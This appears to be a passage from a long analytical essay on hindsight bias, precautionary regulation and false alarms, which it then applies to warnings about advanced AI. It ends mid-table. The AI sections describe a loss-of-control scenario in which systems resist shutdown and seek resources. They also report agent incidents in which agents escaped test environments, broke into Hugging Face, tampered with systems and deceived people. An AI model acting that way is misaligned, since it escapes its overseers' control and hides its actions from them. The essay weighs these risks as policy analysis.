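The disasters may also look more foreseeable than they were. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 article) describes an experiment in which students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that Britain won put it at 57%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas won put the chance of that result at 38%, compared with 21% among those told no result. Across four stories and 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome always made it seem likelier, by 11 percentage points on average.

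Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the result, the gap was still 9 points. It was about the same when they had to guess how other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Anyone judging a past official also has to guess what someone who did not know the outcome would have thought.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated this detail 5.8 for relevance on a seven-point scale, while those given no ending rated it 4.3. A Boeing pilot's slow reaction in a simulator in 2012 stands out today for the same reason, though at the time it was one test result among a great many.

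Hindsight bias can decide a legal case. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 students whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case debris caught under it and caused a flood. Some students decided before any flood. Others heard the same evidence at a mock trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the first group wanted the watchman, but 57% of those at the trial thought the city should have hired one. In one version of the trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference.

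The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 people, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found the bias in surgeons, nurses and voters, so historians may be prone to it too.

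A dated record of who knew what, like the one for BSE, only partly protects against hindsight, because someone who knows the outcome still chooses which documents to include. Comparing authorities that had the same evidence, such as Norway and Britain on acid pollution, is safer because neither knew the outcome at the time.

An outcome can still be evidence about the decision that preceded it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have neglected this evidence. If an agency puts the chance of an accident at one in a million and the accident happens within a year, the agency may have been extraordinarily unlucky, but a bad estimate is usually the more likely explanation.

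### The case against heeding warnings

Some critics argue that governments heed too many warnings. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made this case in *But Is It True?* (1995). He and his students traced well-known environmental alarms back to the original research and concluded that most were false, unproven or greatly exaggerated. He rejected the precautionary principle because its supporters count the harm a restriction might prevent but overlook the harm it causes. Money spent on removing a trivial risk can't be spent on things that keep people healthy, and richer societies tend to be healthier.

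The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves other patients untreated. He thinks people find clear guidance in the principle only because they notice some risks and miss others. They overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, such as a repeat of a recent disaster. When an outcome is frightening enough, they also stop considering how likely it is, which he calls *probability neglect*. He would still take special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials consider what the precautions cost.

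These are good arguments against hasty bans, but weaker ones against further research. Researchers can study a drug's side effects without keeping it from patients, and Wildavsky's own remedy was to examine the evidence more closely. Neither book gives much support to an official who dismisses a warning without examining the evidence closely.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, collected 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. It counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there. To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner relied first on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. The chapter's list of cases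 breaks down as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false positives were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving irradiated food, and extra maize that American officials had farmers plant in 1971 for fear of a crop disease.

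The swine flu alarm did the most harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one of them died. Scientists found a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

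Officials also closed this debate too early, but in favour of acting on the warning. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Later, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. The programme still went ahead. Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the original decision was wrong given what scientists knew at the time, and hindsight bias is a reason to take that defence seriously. Officials who overreact to a false alarm deserve the same allowance for hindsight as those who dismiss a true warning.

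None of the seven alarms that the chapter lists under Wildavsky's name counted as a false positive. Hansen and Tickner classed five of them as real risks, including global warming. But they reached their low total partly through their definition, which critics have good reason to find too narrow:

- **A harmless product can stay in "the jury is still out" indefinitely.** Showing that something is safe takes large, long studies. The chapter notes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.
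- **An exaggerated alarm can count as a real risk.** Acid rain qualified because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although the same official assessment had found no known damage to most forests.
- **A false alarm doesn't count unless a regulator acts on it.** After a 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link. Because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine, the chapter does not count this as a false positive.

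Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" without proof of harm. In one case, Cox writes, the evidence that dioxin posed a real danger was an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil. The chapter also contains the opposite error, listing BSE as undecided years after the British government had accepted that it was probably killing people. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

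The review gives good reason to distrust lists of famous false alarms, but it does not establish its conclusion that false positives are "few and far between". The 88 cases came from critics' books and articles, so four in 88 is not the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary. If half of the 32 undecided products proved harmless, and regulators had restricted all 16, false positives would rise from four to 20.

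The 11 alarms that no regulator acted on are the most useful group for testing the six signs, because they include warnings that officials rightly dismissed.

### How much the signs should change one's mind

Suppose officials have dismissed 100 warnings, ten of which are true, and the signs appear in 80% of the wrong dismissals and 40% of the right ones. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

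| | Warning true | Warning false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Signs absent | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The warning was true in eight of the 44 dismissals that showed the signs. Seeing the signs therefore raises the chance that a warning is true from 10% to 18%, so the warning is still probably false. Without the signs, the chance falls to under 4%.

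The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. If the signs appear in 80% of wrong dismissals and 40% of right ones, they double the odds that the warning is true from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the chance from 10% to about 18%. If they appeared in only 10% of right dismissals, the chance would rise to 47%. If they appeared equally often in both, it would stay at 10%.

The six signs tend to occur together. A ministry that promotes an industry, for example, has its own reasons both to end awkward research and to play down its advisers' caveats. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the signs as independent and double the odds again for each one, which would take the chance from 10% to 88%.

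### When a small chance justifies an inquiry

An 18% chance may still be well worth investigating. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a rule that American courts use for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person should take a precaution if its cost is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. For an inquiry, one more factor is needed, the chance that it would find the harm in time. An inquiry is then worth holding if

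cost of inquiry < chance the warning is true × chance the inquiry finds the harm × loss avoided.

Suppose a product will do $1.4 billion of damage if the warning about it is true, and a ban costing $400 million would prevent that damage, for a net saving of $1 billion. An inquiry would cost $20 million and have an even chance of finding the harm before it happened. If the warning has an 18% chance of being true, the inquiry is worth about $91 million on average, far more than it costs. When the signs are absent, that chance is roughly 4%, and the inquiry is worth about $18 million, slightly less than it costs.

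An immediate ban is harder to justify because, at 18%, it would prevent an average of $255 million in damage but cost $400 million. A government could therefore reasonably refuse to ban the product and still be wrong to stop studying it.

A fuller calculation would include the harm an inquiry can do by frightening people or blaming a harmless product. Mazur, who has studied technological scares, points out that false alarms also damage regulators' credibility, which makes it harder for them to deal with the next risk.

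With a large enough loss, this formula seems to justify investigating anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection, usually called "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand action by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) addresses it with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. A warning deserves an inquiry when someone can explain how the harm would happen.

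### A dismissal that held up: the Large Hadron Collider

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could explain how it would cause harm. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the LHC to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier collider. Some theories allowed such collisions to create microscopic black holes, which critics feared might stay inside the Earth and consume it. Physics World reported in 2008 that Walter Wagner, who had trained as a nuclear physicist, and a colleague had sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting.

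CERN had published a safety review in 2003 and commissioned a new one before the machine started. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, 2008) began with *cosmic rays*, particles from space that strike the Earth and other bodies, some with far more energy than the LHC could produce. They calculated that cosmic rays had already repeated the LHC's planned programme of collisions about 100,000 times on Earth and a billion times on the Sun. By the 3/*n* rule used above for the leaded petrol study, a billion harmless repetitions put the risk from one programme below about three in a billion.

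But the critics were right that cosmic-ray collisions are not quite like the LHC's. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates flies onward at great speed and might pass through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole they created could be moving slowly enough to stay in the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues answered this objection by considering what would happen if a microscopic black hole did not decay. They expected any such black hole to decay almost at once, but no experiment had directly confirmed the process. A black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun however fast it started, and both have survived. One with no charge might pass through them, but it could not pass through the densest stars, such as white dwarfs. If such black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would long ago have destroyed these dense stars,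 which astronomers still see.

A panel of five physicists then checked the work for CERN's governing council. The Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed the conclusion. It added that the argument from white dwarfs held for the LHC but would need further work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. This gave future officials a specific reason to reopen the question.

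Even this dismissal shows one of the six signs, the judge's dependence on the people it judges. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked for CERN, which was eager to switch the machine on. They also wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", which sounds like Stephen Dorrell's "no conceivable risk" from beef. But dependence matters less when outsiders can see all the evidence. The reviewers had published the reasoning behind their phrase, and it relied on stars that any astronomer could observe. The Federal Aviation Administration could not check Boeing's simulator tests in that way.

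The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without harming anyone. This is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the outcome if it had destroyed the Earth. The better reason to think CERN was right is that its reviewers answered the critics' best objection.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the authors of the 2008 review, once put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. It gives the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. To get the actual probability, one also has to allow for a mistake. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

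P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure. If the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the overall risk would still be about one in a million.

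One in 1,000 is not an especially pessimistic error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. An argument can fail in several ways:

- **The theory is wrong.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm.
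- **The model leaves something out.** In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **The calculation contains a slip.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier American machine, had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The experts had reached the right conclusion but overlooked a flaw in the argument for it.

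Ord and colleagues thought CERN's 2008 review should not settle the question of whether the LHC was safe. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had shown it was that low.

Nobody knows how to estimate that last probability, which is the weak point in this reasoning. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make a disaster likely, and the black-hole scenario would still need several improbable things to be true. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is overconfident than for producing a better one. It also shows the value of a second, independent argument, which reduces the chance that everything fails together. Ord and colleagues credit the work on black holes with having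 three such layers. An official who wants to reassure people about a catastrophic risk should offer several independent arguments instead of a single argument for an even smaller probability.

### How to draw a fairer sample

To test how useful the six signs are, researchers would need a set of dismissed warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur, a professor at Syracuse University, did something similar for warnings in general. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of his book of the same name, he took 31 controversies from between 1948 and 1971 that another researcher had listed by 1977. With decades more evidence, he judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings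 promoted heavily in the press were no more or less likely to be true than others.

Mazur's result suggests that a messenger's position carries some information, although it is a poor guide to any single case. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT, was not working as a scientist at an institution. Mazur also did not examine how officials had responded, so a test of the six signs would need a different design:

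1. Choose a country, a period and a type of document before looking at any outcomes. An example would be every written answer in the British Parliament during the 1980s that rejected a health warning.
2. Leave out warnings that officials acted on, because the action may have prevented the harm. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the millennium computer bug as a possible false alarm, but programmers had spent years fixing it, so the lack of chaos in January 2000 proves little.
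3. Ask people who do not know how each case ended to look for the signs, using only papers written by the date of the dismissal.
4. Ask different people to judge whether each warning was true, and let them answer "still unknown".
5. Compare how often each sign appears in the right and wrong dismissals.

If one in ten dismissed warnings is true, about 100 cases would probably be enough to detect a gap as wide as 80% versus 40%. Detecting a gap of 60% versus 40% would take around 500 cases.

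An easier method is to match each notorious case with a warning that the same government rightly dismissed at about the same time. For BSE, the obvious match is the warning about the MMR vaccine. British health officials defended the vaccine two years after they had to retract their assurances about beef. If they left out their experts' caveats then too, the missing caveat in the BSE statements is weaker evidence than it looks.

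## Checking whether advanced AI resembles the earlier hazards

The six signs come mostly from hazards such as mercury, lead and faulty flight software, which had already hurt people investigators could examine. Warnings about advanced AI mainly concern a catastrophe that has not happened. Some of the signs may therefore need changing before anyone uses them to judge what governments say about AI.

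### The warning and the evidence for it

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes by which AI might cause human extinction. In one, people misuse it, for example to design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. The other, which researchers discuss more, is loss of control:

1. Developers struggle to specify exactly what they want a system to do, much as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.
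2. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable one would tend to resist shutdown and seek resources.
3. AI that can improve AI might quickly become far more capable than people.
4. When people noticed such a system doing the wrong thing, they would be unable to stop it.

This theory includes an explanation of how the harm could happen, which is enough to distinguish it from the fear that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely the harm is, and a critic can dispute every step of the explanation.

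Some evidence for the early steps comes from *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that its agents had escaped restricted test environments, worked together and tampered with company systems, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). In July they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By mid-October the company had listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). METR, a group that tests AI systems, lists 44 cases from several companies in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone.

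These incidents show that agents sometimes knowingly do what their users or developers would forbid, and sometimes hide it, but not that an agent could defeat a determined effort to stop it. METR found that routine monitoring could have caught every case in its catalogue, though it could not rule out worse cases that companies had missed or not disclosed. The total of 19 incidents is also hard to interpret, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many tasks the agents attempted, and because better monitoring finds more incidents.

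Governments also test the most capable models. A dangerous act in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous act, the 3/*n* rule implies that it could still misbehave in one task in 1,000, or 1,000 times a day if people give it a million tasks a day. This estimate also assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and Barkett and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot verify this.

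Expert estimates address extinction directly but are hard to check. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%, according to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that he trusts this figure about as much as economists' long-range forecasts and would not base policy on it alone. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading researchers disagree so widely that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. The survey shows that the worry is common in the field, but it is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

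### Where the comparison breaks down

An official who doubted the warning about Minamata in 1956 could have visited the hospital and counted the patients, but if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to count the victims. The statement "There is no evidence that AI has caused a catastrophe" would remain true until it was too late to act, so the public can learn almost nothing from it about the worst case.

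Officials faced a similar problem at Fukushima Daiichi, which no tsunami had flooded before 2011. They could still have asked how the harm would happen and what might give early notice of it. Misbehaving AI agents may be an early sign, as the convulsing cats were in Minamata, but a less direct one. The cats had eaten the same fish as the people, whereas AI agents would need abilities that METR had not seen to get from today's incidents to causing extinction. METR judged that agents were far from able to keep running if people made a serious effort to shut them down.

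AI also changes much faster than the earlier hazards did. In 2024 Bengio wrote that dialogue systems did not reason or plan as well as people. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that by September 2026 agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). An official who had dismissed the risk in 2024 because AI planned badly would have needed a new argument within two years. British ministers, by contrast, relied on the Southwood report's view of BSE for seven years. With AI, an assessment that was sound when made can go out of date before the next scheduled review.

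The most important difference is that officials may be unable to correct a mistake with advanced AI. In the earlier cases, the British and Japanese governments eventually admitted what had happened, paid compensation and changed the rules. Swoboda and colleagues write that humanity would probably get only one chance with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Barkett and colleagues add that investigators could reconstruct earlier disasters and learn from them, which might be impossible after a large enough AI failure. These concerns apply only to the worst case. People can learn from smaller failures, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach, but nobody knows whether enough small failures would come before a large one.

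### Companies that announce the hazard

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to keep asking for more research. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts them with AI executives, who say their own products could one day wipe out civilisation. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

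Makers of leaded petrol called their additive a gift of God, whereas Lehane quotes OpenAI's chief scientist calling for "extreme caution" and asks Congress for mandatory safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that a company spokesperson called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented" and an important moment for AI safety.

But a company can warn about AI in general and still say little about its own failures. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been editing a German-language coding forum, and counted more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to incidents it had already shared. Regulators need the details of particular failures more than they need general warnings. They would not have learned about Boeing's worrying simulator test from the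 company's statements about the importance of safety.

People explain the companies' warnings in three ways.

The best evidence that an AI company is sincerely alarmed is action that hurts its own business. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause is not conclusive evidence, since another breach would also have hurt OpenAI's business.

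**A bid for favourable rules.** In the simplest version of this theory, large companies want rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Lehane's proposals do not fit it well, because they would apply to a handful of rich laboratories, including OpenAI, and exempt start-ups. But Lehane also hopes that OpenAI's own system for reporting incidents will help to shape federal policy. A company that writes the first draft of the rules can gain a great deal even if they apply to it.

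**A distraction from present harms.** In 2023, as the European Union negotiated its AI Act, politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. Executives including Elon Musk then called for a moratorium on new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them stopped work. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Months later, according to Kayser-Bril, von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act.

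This sequence fits the distraction theory but does not prove it. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that talk of extinction had crowded out other concerns and found few. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts. But their examples are mostly American, so they do not address the complaint about Brussels. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a moratorium.

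Critics also suspect that companies disclose such incidents for publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The breach still happened, whatever OpenAI's motive for describing it.

A company's motives affect how much its warning should count as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cigarette company would admit a danger 20% of the time if the danger was real and 1% of the time if it was not. An admission would then multiply the odds of danger by 20, raising a 10% chance to 69%. If an AI company would give a warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% when it was not, because warnings attract attention, its warning would raise the same 10% only to 14%. So even a self-serving warning is no reason to lower an estimate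 of the danger. Warnings from people without a commercial stake should be judged separately. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the risks.

### The sceptics' case

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the extinction warning "nonsense with no basis in fact". In the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he places it in a long series of panics. His examples include a magazine's 1964 announcement of an age of famine, which was followed by an age of obesity, and the belief among writers in the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has eight billion people, could not support four billion. Lewis argues that companies and commentators have learned to exploit frightening stories because they attract larger audiences. He also argues that regulation based on this fear will hold back economies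 and hurt poorer people more than elites.

Other sceptics dispute the steps of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." They also cite Blake Richards and others, who argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, so people would have many chances to stop.

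Another argument is that AI does serious harm when people design it carelessly, trust it too much or use it maliciously. On this view, governments already have good reasons to prevent these harms, and doing so would also reduce any risk of extinction, so they have little need to study takeover scenarios. Kroll and colleagues, who draw on the study of industrial accidents, similarly reject the idea of risk "from AI". They argue that accidents come from the way people, organisations and technology interact, and that unexpected behaviour in complex software doesn't prove it has new abilities.

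These arguments make a serious case. Nobody has observed the decisive steps towards extinction, people would have to miss many chances to prevent it, and precautions have downsides. An official who explained this reasoning in public, and said what would change their mind, would be answering the warning properly.

The history is the weakest part of Lewis's argument. It lists only alarms that Lewis considers false, so it is as selective as a list containing only disasters. One of them hardly counts as a false alarm, because a pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Covid-19 appeared that year and killed seven million by Lewis's figure. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war once threatened humanity's existence, which means a technology can do so.

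The argument from human error shows that ordinary regulation is useful, but not that it is enough. As Swoboda and colleagues reply, officials may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which errors matter most.

The argument that people would have chances to stop a dangerous AI is harder to answer. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could persuade or trick people into giving it what it needed. But they define it as far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion, so its success follows almost directly from the definition. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone can build such a system, and how soon.

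People can use those chances only if they are paying attention. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, suggested that humans would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. Forlini reports that ten years later, OpenAI did not learn of three incidents from June until August or September. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but an official who plans to stop AI development later still needs somebody to watch for the right moment. Pinker's advice is therefore a reason for governments to keep the question open.

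### The argument from ordinary risk management

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about AI and extinction. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editorial overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home someone with a dangerous heart problem.

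Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. If the survey's median of 5% were 1,000 times too high, the true figure would be one in 20,000, still 500 times above that limit. The comparison is loose because "developing AI" is not a clear unit like a flight, but it does show how much someone has to establish to dismiss the risk confidently. CERN's reviewers tried to meet such a standard with calculations that outsiders could check. Price and Connelly doubt that *Nature*'s editors could have had the expertise to meet it.

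They take no side on whether the danger is real. Their advice to listen to experts is hard to follow with AI, because someone can be very good at building it and poor at forecasting its effects. They compare AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. They acknowledge that the engineers were predicting the failure of a system they had designed, while AI researchers were warning about systems that nobody had built.

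Bengio answers several of the sceptics. He says people do not usually ask others to stop discussing climate change to protect the debate about child labour. He also argues that a 5% chance is far too large for the comparison with Pascal's wager, from which "Pascal's mugging" takes its name, to hold. If nobody can calculate the risk reliably, he says, governments should study it more.

Bengio also wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That is a reasonable condition for treating the question as settled, but as a condition for developing AI at all, it would be as impossible to meet as Grace Burnham's demand for conclusive proof that leaded petrol was safe.

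### What *Challenger* can teach AI companies

Barkett and colleagues apply to AI the *normalisation of deviance*, an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the *Challenger* disaster. People break a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they come to see the breach as normal. Engineers had found erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but because each shuttle came back safely, managers grew more confident that the erosion was acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers objected that the cold could make the seals fail, but by then the burden of proof had shifted to them to show that the launch was unsafe.

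Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this drift in past disasters and see all of them in AI companies:

- pressure to release products quickly;
- the belief that past success proves safety;
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people in charge;
- overseers who lose their independence.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

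The same facts could mean that companies are learning. A laboratory that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards or correcting a mistake. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether the changes follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to drift. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 followed a safety failure, which looks like learning, but a single revision does not establish a pattern. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the three famous disasters they chose show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

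Kroll and colleagues draw different lessons from many of the same accidents. One is that an organisation may reject bad news by changing the test. When an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Another lesson is that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, so an AI model that passes its tests may still be dangerous once a company connects it to other software and hurried staff use it.

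Barkett and colleagues think a large AI failure might be unrecoverable, while Kroll and colleagues regard talk of extinction as a distraction from real systems. Past disasters cannot settle that disagreement, because they provide no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or what it would do. They do provide evidence about how organisations handle warnings, and AI companies are human organisations much like NASA.

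An analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. The differences are large: private companies lead AI development, software is harder to inspect than uranium, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that such comparisons can still show which policies would fail. One of the works concerns the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned about atomic bombs before anyone had built one. His case resembles the present warnings about AI more closely than the case of mercury poisoning does. Szilard's efforts to control the research had limited success at best.

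### The six signs, adapted

Most of the changes follow from how fast AI is developing and the lack of a second chance. Each sign also has an opposite version, which applies to officials who treat catastrophe as certain and stop listening to objections.

| Sign | When officials dismiss the warning | When officials treat catastrophe as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance beyond the advice | They apply advice about today's models to future ones, or drop its caveats | They turn "possible" into "likely", or present a survey estimate as a measurement |
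| "No evidence" from a weak search | They cite the lack of a catastrophe, or tests that could not have found the danger | They treat the lack of proof of safety as proof of danger |
| No arrangement for reopening | They set no review date, or no new ability or incident that would bring the review forward | They impose a ban and name no finding that would lift it |
| The inquiry ended | They take away testers' money, staff or access to new models | They stop research that might show the risk to be small |
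| The messengers discredited | They answer the warning only by calling it hype or a plea for favourable rules | They answer sceptics only by calling them industry mouthpieces |
| A judge dependent on those it judges | They rely on AI companies for test results, incident reports or expert staff | They rely on companies or campaigners who gain from alarm |

The last two signs need the most care. AI companies now supply both the products and many of the warnings, so a government that depends on them could be misled into underestimating or overestimating the risks. Commentators have interests too. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a July 2026 column, complained that few people were willing to face the implications of the Hugging Face breach. It disclosed that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. That connection is relevant to judging the column but does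 not make its argument wrong.

Wrongly dismissing a warning about AI could do more harm than wrongly acting on one. A government can lift an unnecessary ban, although patients may have waited longer for a medicine in the meantime, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms about AI than about most products, though officials still need to check whether the alarm is justified.

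Even if the danger is real, the choice of remedy remains open. After Hiroshima, few people doubted that nuclear weapons were dangerous. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the technology under international control. By one account that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

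## Applying the signs to the United States government

In late 2026, views of advanced AI differed within the United States government. President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, a task force he had appointed commissioned a report on the risks, and members of Congress asked why the government's testers had stopped publishing. Citing only one of these can make the government look reckless or diligent.

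A dated record helps here, as it did with BSE. Unlike the BSE record, this one lists statements and actions in separate columns, because an official can deny a danger and still fund research on it. Each entry also names who spoke or acted.

| Date | Statements | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Trump repeals the 2023 order on AI safety |
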